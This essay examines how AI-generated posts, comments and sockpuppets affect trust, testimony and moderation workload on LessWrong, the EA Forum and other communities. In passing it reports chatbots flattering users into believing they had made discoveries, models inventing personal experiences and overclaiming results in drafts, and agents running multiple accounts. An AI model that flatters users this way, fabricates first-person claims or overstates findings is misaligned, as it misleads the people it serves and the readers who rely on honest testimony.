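# Keeping Expert Online Communities Trustworthy When Participation Can Be Generated

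## Why expert forums are trusted, and what cheap text changes

An expert online community is a discussion site where specialists and serious amateurs publish research notes, criticise one another's arguments and build reputations under lasting names. The ones that work well are high-trust communities, where members take one another's statements as sincere and worth reading without checking each one. This trust depends on the assumption that whoever wrote a post put some effort into it, believes what it says, and is a person with no other account on the site.

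Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, weaken all three assumptions. Free accounts had weakened the last one long before LLMs did. Generated participation means posts, comments or votes that an AI system produces wholly or largely, whether or not a person submits them.

### The forums and how they run

Much of the public argument about AI safety takes place on three connected sites. The oldest is LessWrong, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for readers of his roughly 700 blog posts on human rationality. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, one of his motives was to help people reason better about AI. By 2015, the site's activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to a short history on the EA Forum. A full-time team relaunched it in late 2017 and became the organisation Lightcone Infrastructure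 in 2021.

The same team runs the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 for research on making powerful AI systems act in line with human values and is much harder to join. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 FAQ entry, about 50 to 100 members could post without review, and working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. Everyone else can submit work for review, which may take a few days, or post it on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it to the Alignment Forum. The two sites share a database, and the AI Alignment Forum's *welcome and faq* explains that new Alignment Forum posts appear on LessWrong automatically.

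The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The forum covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI. It invites students, academics and independent researchers to post, and encourages people to share unfinished work.

Karma, the score that a post and its author receive from votes, determines most of what readers see on these sites. Members can cast ordinary or strong votes, and strong votes count for more when the voter has more karma. In an example from the EA Forum's user manual, a post with one upvote (+1), three strong upvotes (+2 each) and one downvote (−1) has a score of 6. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. Agreement votes don't affect karma, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion.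 The EA Forum doesn't require any karma to post, comment or vote.

Moderators deal mostly with newcomers. On LessWrong, a moderator reviews each new user's first post or comment before it goes live. Rejected submissions go on a public page, without the username, so that others can check the moderators' judgement. Users whose karma turns negative go back into review, and moderators respond to repeated trouble with warnings, limits on how often the user can post, and finally bans. The EA Forum has a lighter process, checking each new user's first post for spam before it reaches the front page.

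### Effort as a filter

A great deal of filtering happens before any moderator is involved, when a would-be author decides whether a post is worth writing. Suppose acceptance (approval, upvotes, useful replies) is worth *B* to the author, writing costs *C*, and the author puts the chance of acceptance at *p*. Posting pays when *pB* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *B*.

Suppose the benefit an author hopes to get from a post is worth 10 hours of their time. If the post takes 5 hours to write, only authors who think they have more than a 50% chance of getting that benefit will write it. If a model writes it in 2 minutes, the threshold falls to 2/600, so anyone who sees a chance above about 0.3% should post.

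Suppose 100 would-be authors have chances of writing an acceptable post that are spread evenly from zero to one, and they judge those chances correctly. If a post takes 5 hours, 50 of them post, and about 37 of the posts are good enough to accept. If it takes 2 minutes, practically all 100 post, and about 50 of the posts are acceptable. The forum gains a dozen or so good posts that nobody would otherwise have written, but its moderators have to reject four times as many posts (50 instead of 12 or 13). A real pool of would-be authors probably has many more people with low chances, which would mean even more rejections for each good post gained.

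Economists have long said the same of academic journals. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites work from 2005 observing that slow editorial decisions discourage authors from submitting weak papers. Lawford also reports a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, although only about 25% of papers were accepted. An author that confident easily clears the 50% threshold. The effort required to submit therefore screens out authors who lack confidence, which is only loosely related to the quality of their papers.

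Authors do better at ranking their own work. At another conference, their rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Lawford bases the case for quotas on this ability, since an author limited to two papers has to pick the best two, even if their hopes for both are inflated. The preprint server arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month since October 2026. On an open forum, though, a user can double their quota by opening a second account.

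Effort also carries information about the author. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) defines a mental proof as an observable act that certifies something unobservable about a mind. An act can reveal ability if it is easier for people who have that ability, or reveal who cares most about the result if it is equally hard for everyone. A tool that halves the effort for everyone preserves some of the signal, but one that makes the act as easy for people without the ability as for people with it destroys the signal. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that people outside established networks lose the most, because they have no reputation to offer in place of the proof.

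The best measurements of this come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) fitted a model to job applications on Freelancer.com, then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) observed part of this process directly when the same site gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. A forum's equivalent of a work history is karma and a list of past posts, which a newcomer doesn't have.

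### When reading costs more than writing

Writing used to take longer than reading, and that protected readers. In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the software engineer Martsinovich calls this protection "proof-of-thought", because a human had spent time on even a flawed text. Brooks (2026) describes a tutor who sent parents a weekly progress update and got back a 3,000-word email that had probably taken seconds to generate, with section headings and the son's name in bold throughout.

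At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word post takes 12 minutes to read. An author who spent 5 hours on it put in 25 minutes of work for each minute of reading, compared with ten seconds for an author who spent 2 minutes on it. If a hundred people finish the post before agreeing that it has no substance, the community has spent 20 hours reading something that may have taken 2 minutes to produce.

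Readers will adapt, though not necessarily well. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. They know only the author's reputation *ρ*, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader gains *V* from using a correct paper and loses *D* from using a wrong one, and checking takes effort *c*. Checking beats ignoring when *ρV* > *c*, and beats trusting when (1 − *ρ*)*D* > *c*. If *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, readers check a paper when its author's reputation is between 0.2 and 0.9. If *c* is 0.5, they check only when the reputation is between 0.5 and 0.75, and if *c* is two-thirds, they check nothing.

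When papers take less effort to write, more of them compete for the same attention, which raises *c*. The range of authors whose work gets checked then narrows from both ends, so more outsiders go unread and more established names go unchecked. Kuhle also shows that the effect reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally more than the effort of writing. This is a theoretical result about journals, without data, and it takes reputations as given. But forum moderators who spend most of their time on new accounts could easily overlook the part about established names.

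### The price of free names

Falling back on reputation works only if reputations stay attached to people, and on most forums anyone can easily create a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out the consequences in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, well before language models became a concern. A pseudonym here is a lasting name, other than the person's legal one, that gathers a reputation.

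In the 1999 draft of the article, Friedman and Resnick describe a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a new arrival.

With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. This fails when names are free to replace, because a player can cheat, then return under a new name and be treated as a cooperative newcomer. Veterans therefore have to treat newcomers badly enough, and often enough, that players gain nothing by starting again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". The loss falls first on new arrivals, most of whom have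 done nothing wrong. If a share *α* of the population leaves and is replaced each round, dues lower the average payoff from 1 to about 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), a loss of roughly 5% when a tenth of the players turn over and 11% when a fifth do.

A community could instead trust every newcomer until somebody cheats, then have everyone stop cooperating permanently. In theory that threat would deter cheating, but in practice one troll or one accidental mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable pattern of behaviour does appreciably better than dues. Entry fees don't solve the problem either, because a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat shuts out poor participants. They proposed giving each person a single unreplaceable pseudonym in each community, a precursor of what is now called proof of personhood.

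In one reported case, a girl who said she was 15 spent months writing to an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, and turned out to be deceiving them. Many parents stopped posting. Members then agreed to send a coordinator evidence that they were parents, and the new suspicion in the group discouraged some newcomers.

First-post review and reduced voting power for low-karma accounts are dues of this kind. The model fits imperfectly because reputation in it only gives people a reason to behave, whereas members of a research forum also treat reputation as evidence of skill. A worse problem is that dues deter only while they take effort to meet, and newcomers to a forum usually meet them by writing useful comments for a few months. The EA Forum's policy on generated text (2026) describes a user who feeds popular posts to an LLM and asks for thoughtful replies to build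 a reputation, and it treats this as spam that earns a ban. The same person could do this with ten accounts. If moderators respond by raising the dues, honest newcomers who write their own comments have to do all the extra work themselves.

### Five kinds of generated participation

Complaints about "AI slop" run together several practices that do different damage.

The mildest case is human text that a model has polished. In the discussion of LessWrong's March 2026 policy, Neel Nanda, who writes there about the inner workings of AI models, said that he dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. A real person still puts in effort and holds the opinions, but readers can no longer treat good prose as a hint of good thinking. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) makes the same point about journals, where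 reviewers' weakness for polish did little harm as long as polish was hard to produce.

A person may also post a model's draft. In the EA Forum's example, a user gives an LLM a list of bullet points, asks for a post, and publishes the result unchanged. This breaks the assumption that the poster made an effort, and often the assumption that they are sincere, because the text can contain claims they don't believe or never noticed. Whether the poster can repair this by vouching for the text is a question about testimony, meaning statements that a speaker offers on their own authority.

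Essays by people whom a chatbot has convinced that they made a discovery are a sadder case. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a LessWrong essay of July 2025, addresses users who believe that they and their chatbot have found a new framework for AI alignment. The chatbot may even have recommended posting it on LessWrong. These writers are usually sincere, and some have worked on a problem for a long time. In terms of the inequality above, the chatbot raises *p* as well as lowering *C*, because its praise persuades the writer that acceptance is likely. Readers may be unable to judge the idea by the effort behind it, even when that effort was great, since the finished text reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless. Experienced readers have seen dozens of worthless ones and stop reading at the first signs of machine style, which is hard on the occasional writer who is right.

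An autonomous agent is an AI system that acts without a person approving each step, for instance by opening an account, reading a thread and posting a reply. Unless a human vouches for the reply, it breaks all three assumptions. LessWrong's 2025 policy allows agents to write and submit text only under an existing human account, with a human collaborator who puts in real thought and vouches for the result. It makes one exception, for an agent that has little-known information and believes that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

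The last kind is many accounts under one operator. A sockpuppet is an account whose owner also runs another in the same community, and LessWrong forbids using one to upvote one's own posts. Sockpuppets are much older than LLMs, and an operator who only wants votes needs no text. Readers assume that different accounts belong to different people, but even when every comment is careful and sincere, five people who seem to agree may be one person. Models make it easier to give each account its own voice and history, and an operator can let agents run the accounts entirely. The evidence is in how the accounts relate to one another, so reading a single comment closely won't expose a sockpuppet.

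## Does it matter who wrote the words?

A member who posts a model's draft may agree with every sentence in it. Some readers think authorship then doesn't matter, since the words would be the same either way. Others feel misled even if they can't find a mistake. LessWrong's moderators mostly side with the second group, and their 2026 policy draws on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by site member TsviBT.

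### The testimony argument

TsviBT's argument runs in four steps:

1. When people read one another's words, what they mainly want is contact with the mind that produced them.
2. As of 2025, no such mind stands behind text from an LLM.
3. Generated text therefore can't do the job in communication that human text does.
4. So nobody should share it as if someone had written it, and readers who come across it shouldn't read it that way.

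TsviBT argues that how people respond to a statement depends on what they think lies behind it. This responds to an obvious objection to the first step, that readers see only the text, so identical paragraphs should affect them in the same way however they were produced. Someone who writes "this method won't scale" also implies that they believe it, that they have good reasons, that it matters to the discussion, and that they will explain what they mean if asked. Readers rely on these assurances because they can't verify most of what they read, especially expert opinions and personal stories.

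Readers trust the assurances because a speaker who gives them carelessly loses reputation. Readers remember who was right, and may trust one person about maths and another about handling people. They also trace claims back to their origin. In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both heard it from Eve, David has one witness instead of two. Generated text makes it easy to mistake one source for several. Five members could ask the same chatbot and post its claim in different wordings, and readers would count five opinions.

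Much of this trust is automatic. In a comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), one reader described giving Claude a half-written paper to see what it would produce. Some of Claude's reasoning was hard to follow, and the reader had no confidence that it made sense. With human authors, the reader had always assumed that a difficult passage was worth the effort.

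The second step drew the most criticism. TsviBT says that generated text has no live concepts underneath it, no mind that keeps investigating after the text is finished, and nobody whom readers can question or hold to the community's norms. Commenters replied that models do investigate, and pointed to GPT-5 writing code and correcting itself on a hard science problem. TsviBT answered that this sort of investigation doesn't create interesting new concepts. Neither side could settle that, and the premise, which begins "as of 2025", may not stay true for long.

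The point about holding someone to account is stronger, and philosophers have developed it. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) start from the common view that machines can't be responsible for what they do. They argue that asserting something is an action, so a machine that can't be responsible for its actions can't testify either. *AI assertion* requires that those who deal with a machine be able to sanction it, a condition that a machine might one day meet. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* questions whether theories designed around human speakers should decide the matter.

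### Two arguments that assume less

A forum can object to generated text without settling whether machines have minds. The objection in LessWrong's March 2026 policy post requires only that someone other than the named author produced the text. The post compares this to plagiarism, which both steals credit and misinforms readers about what the poster believes. A reader might ask why the poster is so confident of a claim. If the honest answer is that the poster didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't very confident, the text has misled readers.

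Someone can accept this version of the argument and still think that LLMs have minds. One commenter on TsviBT's essay wrote that generated text, whatever else it may be, "is not your testimony". The argument applies equally to text by a human ghostwriter. Another commenter made that comparison and added that ghostwriters had never troubled forums because they cost so much more than a model.

Heavy editing by a model can be as bad as drafting because it can change how much confidence the text expresses. Suppose an author writes "we saw a small effect in two of the five runs" and a model changes this to "we observed an effect across several runs". The new sentence is arguably true, but it expresses more confidence than the author has. The policy post says that such changes are hard to catch because readers, including the author, tend not to read typical LLM prose closely.

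Raemon, another LessWrong moderator, argued in the discussion of the policy that anyone who posts a text implicitly vouches that each statement in it is interesting and belongs in the wider conversation, whether or not it is their own opinion. Raemon considered this a bigger concern than false "I" statements. A generated paragraph can be true, and the poster can believe it, even though no one has decided that it is worth a reader's time. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the writer Gwern similarly describes reading as a gift that readers give because they believe the author tried to make the comment worthwhile.

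This standard is demanding in practice. In *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a thread on the Swift programming language forum, a moderator asked people who post with LLMs to review every line for accuracy and repetition. The moderator expected that anyone who did this properly would probably never save time.

Raemon's argument and the testimony argument can lead to different judgments of the same post. A member who openly quotes a model and says "this is the best objection I've found" has chosen the passage for its readers, which meets Raemon's standard, and hasn't passed off anyone's words as their own. A member who posts a transcript of 40 minutes of sincere rambling easily passes the testimony test, but hasn't checked that each part is worth reading.

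### Dictated and redrafted posts

Neel Nanda, who dictates his drafts and has Gemini tidy them, asked the moderators whether he would have to label whole posts as LLM output. He listed four of his posts, several of them popular, and said he would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere than label them. He proposed instead that an author should stand by the content as much as if he had written it himself. He would cut any false testimony the model added.

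A moderator replied that this was roughly the real standard, but that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Members with high karma had made the mistake too, though less often than newcomers. The moderators had no complaint about Nanda's four posts and accepted light editing of dictated text. The two sides largely agree on what an author owes readers, but disagree about whether to take the author's word that the standard has been met.

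Another member in the discussion used the same method with Claude and reported no real difference from his normal writing. He later reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them "basically useless", and started rewriting everything by hand. He thought his dictation hadn't been detailed enough to convey complicated ideas. This is only one case, but he had sincerely stood by those texts shortly before.

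The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers an explanation in the post that Daily Nous reports. Reading a sentence and agreeing with it takes much less thought than writing one, so an approximate word already on the page tends to stay. Authors also don't know everything that shapes their word choice, and can't tell what they would have written instead. JustisMills, in *Don't Let LLMs Write for You* (2026), describes this happening with the abstract of an academic paper. Claude's version looked good to JustisMills, who edits for a living and noticed only after rewriting it from scratch that it included unnecessary material and stressed unimportant points.

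JustisMills concludes that people whose thinking is clear can and should write the text themselves. That is much easier in a first language. A scientist replied that most scientific authors are not native English speakers, that journals reject broken English, and that many researchers can't afford a professional editor, so an LLM is an enormous improvement for them. The scientist added that nearly all PhD application letters from non-native speakers now share the same LLM style, so the style no longer counts against anyone, and a letter written well in a human style stands out.

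TsviBT says that readers should want the author's own clumsy version, because they can often work out what a struggling author meant, and a model's rewrite removes the evidence they would use. This is generous, but the author has to trust that strangers will be equally patient. Translation is a better option for someone who can write the whole piece in their own language, because they make every assertion themselves. They may still not know English well enough to notice when a "may" has become a "does", but posting the original below the translation would at least let bilingual readers check. Even a commenter who would happily see LLM-assisted writing banned from LessWrong suggested exceptions for plain transcription and translation.

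### Borrowed phrases and borrowed facts

One LessWrong member asked about a smaller case, in which he describes an experience to a chatbot, it calls the experience a process "having reached equilibrium", and he uses that phrase in a post. Under the policy, text with language borrowed from an LLM no longer counts as human-written. Another member objected that this would make it risky to discuss any topic with a model, in case it suggested the best available term. The moderators answered that they meant whole phrases, such as the headings chatbots often write, and that individual terms and useful concepts were fine. The testimony argument supports this, because someone who can explain a term in their own words has adopted it, just as people adopt terms from books.

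Facts are a harder problem. The policy allows a post whose facts and arguments came from a model, as long as a person wrote the words. One commenter thought this was backwards. He said he cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the sentences, and he wanted authors to flag any fact they hadn't verified independently. Another suggested that authors should be able to defend each claim without consulting an LLM.

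An example came up in the same discussion. LessWrong's moderators had curated a post about solar storms, meaning they had picked it out for special attention, and the research for it had involved LLMs. A reader then reported that an expert considered the plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post tentatively agreed that it contained more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought that the core thesis was fine and that complaints about LLM research missed the point.

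The commenter's complaint is a good one, even if this is ordinary carelessness. People have always copied bad facts from search engines and poor sources, as the usual reply points out, but the testimony argument applies to that carelessness too. An author who repeats a chatbot's claim in their own words is telling readers that the author has good reason to believe it. If that isn't so, the post is worse testimony than a generated paragraph that the author checked line by line. LessWrong's 2025 policy did require authors to vouch for everything in the resulting text. But moderators can't see whether an author looked anything up, though they can look for a model's phrasing.

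### Proofs, and judging on merit alone

Who wrote a text matters less when readers can check its claims themselves. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two LessWrong posts that turn out to be LLM output. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. The other post collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, from interviews in nursing homes. The number is as valuable as before, because anyone can check it by computer, but the interviews are worthless, whether or not readers could tell that a model wrote them.

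Mathematicians have begun to separate writing a proof from taking responsibility for it. *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces a statement by the developers of an AI system that finds proofs. They say that claiming human authorship would misrepresent the work, but they take responsibility for the proofs being correct, having helped to write them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Blanchard (2025), in *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*, reports a proposal by the mathematician Emily Riehl that generated mathematical text shouldn't count as a proof unless it meets extra conditions. Even after a computer has checked a proof, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the title says and that the result is worth knowing.

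Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but he argues that readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention and how closely to check them. Knowing that an expert wrote a text is such evidence. He is responding to the suggestion that if authorship doesn't matter for a proof, it shouldn't matter for anything. On this view, readers should judge every post on its merits, and caring about its origin is a form of the ad hominem fallacy, which attacks the speaker instead of the argument.

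A little probability shows when this reply works. Let *π* be the share of posts from some source that are sound. Suppose a reader's quick check passes a fraction *s* of sound posts and a fraction *f* of unsound ones. The chance that a post which passes is sound is then

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose a reader's check passes 90% of sound posts and 30% of unsound ones. If half of a careful author's posts are sound, one that passes has a 75% chance of being sound. If only a tenth of unreviewed generated posts are sound, one that passes has a 25% chance. The reader should therefore trust the careful author's post more, even though both passed the same check. A perfect check would pass no unsound posts, so both chances would rise to 100% and the source would no longer matter. Readers can therefore judge a machine-checked proof on merit alone, but they should also consider the source of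 an essay that most people will skim.

The philosopher Dale Miller pointed out that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that human authorship adds little. A new forum post has no referees, so its readers have to rely on the author much more. Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think better than LLMs is a weak spot in his argument. One critic asked in July 2026 whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. As models improve, *π* for generated text will rise in more fields, and readers will have less reason to discount such text. The point about nodding along will still hold, because it concerns whether the text expresses what the poster thinks.

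### Are people any better?

JenniferRM, a LessWrong member, thinks TsviBT is wrong because humans are "terrible at testimony as well, by default". People repeat things they haven't checked, overstate their confidence, and forget where they heard something. She would give each model its own account, let it gain or lose karma, and hold it responsible for nonsense, as the site does with people.

Testimony is useful partly because readers can learn whom to discount, though a typical person may be less accurate than a good model. If ten members post one model's output under their own names, its mistakes are spread over ten people's records, and nobody finds out how reliable the model is. JenniferRM's proposal would fix this by putting the mistakes on one record. It is also compatible with the policy post's weaker argument, which objects only to presenting a model's words as a person's. It is less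 clear whether losing karma would really sanction a model, since that depends on whether the loss changes anything the model does later.

Her criticism does show that the testimony argument depends on readers asking follow-up questions and remembering the answers. On a busy forum, many claims get no questions, and an author with a bad record may be able to start again under a new name.

### Claims that need a speaker

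The cases above differ mainly in how much a reader can establish without relying on the person who posted.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a reader can do without the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "I'm fairly sure this won't replicate" | Look for reasons in the text, but not learn how sure the author is |
| Experience | "I was surprised by how often it failed" | Usually nothing |
| Recommendation | "Read this paper before the others" | Read them all, which defeats the purpose |
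| Experimental result | "Accuracy rose from 61% to 70%" | Rerun the experiment, if the code and data are public |
| Citation or quotation | "The 2019 survey found the opposite" | Look it up |
| Calculation or formal proof | A proof written in Lean | Check it by hand or by computer |

A model can produce false statements of any of these kinds, but a generated statement of the first three kinds can mislead even if it happens to be right. If a model adds "I was surprised" to a draft, it has invented an experience, even if most people would have been surprised. One of the moderators told Nanda that labelling a post "50% AI written" would barely help, because readers wouldn't know which of the reported experiences had happened.

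Who wrote the words may or may not matter when a paper reports experimental results. One commenter on JustisMills' essay was happy to let Claude write research papers, because the words are only a means of conveying results. Another replied that Claude tends to overclaim and overinterpret, and needs such careful watching that it would often be easier to write the paper oneself. Readers may be able to rerun the experiment, but they also want the researcher's judgement on how much to conclude from it. It also matters how hard a claim is to check. The physics in the solar storms post was checkable in principle, but most readers couldn't have checked it and had to rely on the author and the moderators who had promoted it.

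Most forum posts mix several kinds of claim. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published an essay on LessWrong that he had generated with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited substantially. It included a remark about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager, and another about the views of people he knew. A commenter worried that these statements would lose their value if a model had made them up. Shlegeris then posted the draft he had written before involving Claude, which contained both statements word for word.

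## How much generated text arrives, and what it costs moderators

Moderators face queues of doubtful posts, and nobody knows precisely how long those queues are. Most of the figures come from moderators and members describing their own sites, from memory or after a quick count. Wider surveys cover far more text, but they rely on software to detect generated text. A large randomised experiment on Reddit measured moderators' workload, but it tested reminders about ordinary posting rules and didn't examine generated text.

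### LessWrong's queue

In 2025, a LessWrong moderator wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were posting about an "emergent" process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. But according to another moderator's table, the average for the previous month was closer to 8 a day, up from less than 1 at an earlier point. The posts usually looked generated, and the evidence in them was usually a conversation in which the user had prompted the model to play an AI becoming aware of itself.

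This puzzled the first moderator, who found about 30 new users waiting each morning, and often 60, and had the impression that the team rejected more than three quarters of them for generated text. One likely reason was that submissions piled up because the moderators tended to put off reviewing them. The table also left out comments, which added another 80 items that month. Eight posts a day plus 80 comments a month is nearly 11 items a day, at the low end of the original estimate. Eight months later, the moderator remembered that estimate as 15 to 20 a day. Recollections like these are good evidence that the load rose sharply, but they are too unreliable to establish by how much.

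LessWrong probably also gets more of this material than other forums its size. One member spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong. LessWrong's figures therefore can't be scaled up to estimate how many people elsewhere write similar posts.

In late 2025, a LessWrong moderator said the team was getting about a dozen generated posts a day. Skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes a day, or about 25 to 75 seconds per post. The moderator was replying to a member who had objected that drafting with AI was becoming normal everywhere and that the site's rules were too strict. The reply linked to 12 obviously generated posts from the previous 12 hours, which weren't all of them, and invited the member to read them properly and say which had any merit. The moderator also predicted that relaxing the rules would quickly make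 the site collapse. Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put generated or heavily edited text in marked blocks.

Another user, who opposed that change, gave a much smaller figure. They searched the public page of rejected posts and found about 12 that moderators had manually rejected for LLM writing in six months. The site accepted 507 posts in February 2026 alone, so manual rejections were under 1% of the total. The user thought even 10% might be acceptable for the sake of finding the occasional good post.

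However, this count excluded automatic rejections, which were the vast majority. At a dozen a day, about 2,200 generated posts would arrive in six months. The manual count is small mostly because a filter had taken over much of the work. Accepted posts averaged 18 a day in February. If a dozen generated posts were still arriving each day, moderators or their software were rejecting two generated posts for every three posts they accepted.

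LessWrong's moderators used to intervene much less. In 2016, a moderator announcing a ban explained that, spam aside, the site banned fewer than one account a year on average and left almost everything else to votes. The comparison is imperfect because banning an account is much more serious than rejecting a post, and the site was unusually quiet then. Even so, the moderator admitted that moderators sometimes felt too tired to deal with one banned user who kept returning under new names.

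By early 2026, the moderation queue contained far fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more reports of machine learning experiments that the poster and ChatGPT had worked on for months. These reports used the right vocabulary and sounded plausible at a glance, but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. Moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. Later, some users said that Claude had asked for help contacting its creators, including two in a single week. Moderators' work could therefore increase even if the number of posts fell, because a plausible experiment takes longer to judge than a claim about a chatbot's spiritual awakening.

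### Readers do the sorting on the EA Forum

In September 2026, a daily reader of the EA Forum complained that its list of new posts had become exhausting. Each day brought 15 to 20 posts, mostly by brand-new users, and many had long, vague titles and a single upvote. The long, complicated ones the reader opened were usually entirely generated. The reader suspected that some of the accounts belonged to bots that signed up and posted by themselves.

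When another member asked for examples, the reader went through the 14 posts on that day's list. The reader considered some of them fully generated. A few others came from day-old accounts and were either human-written or a mix of human and generated text. These had no summary or clear thesis, and the reader didn't know what to make of them. The reader added that most days were much the same.

The member who had asked for examples skimmed three of the posts and couldn't see why the forum should discourage them. They were about designing reward systems, whether memory could give an AI a sense of self, and directing resources to widows. This member worked more than 60 hours a week and often had no time to develop and write up an idea without Claude or ChatGPT. Some generated posts are therefore contributions the forum wouldn't otherwise get, but they are no quicker to assess.

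LessWrong's moderators reject most of this material before other members see it, while the EA Forum's check is lighter. According to *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), the forum's moderators send most newcomers' non-spam posts to the front page, though over the past year they have moved more low-quality posts to the author's personal blog, where fewer people see them. They consider fully generated text "overwhelmingly likely" to be low-quality or off-topic, but they leave much of the judgement to readers and their votes.

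Another member defended this system in reply to the complaint, arguing that a post that is hard to assess will get little karma and soon drop out of sight, so it does little harm. But somebody has to look at a new post before voting on it, or decide from the title that it isn't worth opening. If 100 people each spend 10 seconds on each of the day's 15 titles, they spend about four hours in total on titles alone. A moderator could give every post a full minute and finish in 15 minutes.

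Newcomers suffer most if readers stop looking through new users' posts. The person who complained wanted to find and upvote those posts, and supported stricter rules because generated posts were making them hard to find.

### Reddit, a preprint server and two small forums

Reddit's volunteer moderators encountered the problem early. In the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 of them for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. Together they moderated more than 100 subreddits (Reddit's communities), the largest with over 32 million subscribers.

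Three of the 15 moderators said that generated text had increased their workload. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, which expects detailed answers to questions about history, said that generating an answer was quick but assessing it meant reading all the way through. On r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, a moderator might watch a suspected user for a while before acting, to avoid banning somebody who hadn't used a chatbot. Besides reading posts, moderators compare them with the user's earlier writing, look into the account's history and deal with the argument that follows an accusation.

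Seven moderators said the volume of generated text had fallen after their communities made rules about it. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency said they would have called it a top concern in early 2023, but that it had since calmed down a lot. This suggests that many people who post generated text mean no harm and will stop when they learn that others don't want it. Some may instead have carried on and got better at hiding it, which would have looked the same to the moderators. Rules have little effect on automated accounts, though. The moderators of r/AskHistorians had to ask Reddit's staff for help when bots using ChatGPT attacked the subreddit.

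These interviews can't show how common the problem was across Reddit, because Lloyd and colleagues sought out communities that restricted generated text and concentrated on large ones. About 4% of the subreddits whose rules they collected in 2023 had a rule about AI, compared with 20% of the largest 1%. They didn't check the moderators' accounts of rising or falling volume against logs, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

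Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, have had similar trouble. SocArXiv, which covers the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen, said the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, encourage people submitting such papers to go elsewhere, and allow time to write a policy. He published no figures, but the decision to pause most submissions on a subject suggests the problem was serious.

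SocArXiv's pause applied to papers about AI models, whether a person or a model had written them. Moderators can recognise a paper's subject from its title much faster than they can decide who wrote it. But the rule turns away careful researchers who study AI models, and it doesn't stop generated papers on other subjects, such as housing policy. SocArXiv made some exceptions for empirical research on AI in society, so moderators still had to consider those papers case by case. An AI safety forum couldn't copy this approach, because it would exclude most of the forum's own subject matter.

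Small forums have fewer people to share the work. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run forums on the Discourse software, one owner described more and more new users posting topics that read more like a thesis than a conversation. Moderating these topics was taking too much of a small team's time, and some users became argumentative. The owner set up an AI agent, based on GPT-5.5, that checks new members' topics for signs of generated text, flags them and sends a polite explanation. Moderators can reverse its decisions. The owner reported that the agent was very accurate and that moderation took far less time, but gave no numbers. A forum owner also has no easy way to find the generated posts that such an agent misses.

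A forum for developers of scientific Python software reported a big increase in spam that its filter hadn't caught. In *Combating the recent spate of spam posts*, an administrator announced a trial of LLM-based filtering, put all topics by new users into a review queue, and asked for volunteers to help approve them. The administrator didn't identify the spam as generated, but the case shows how a failing filter can create more work for moderators, because someone must then approve every honest newcomer's topics too.

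### How common generated text is elsewhere

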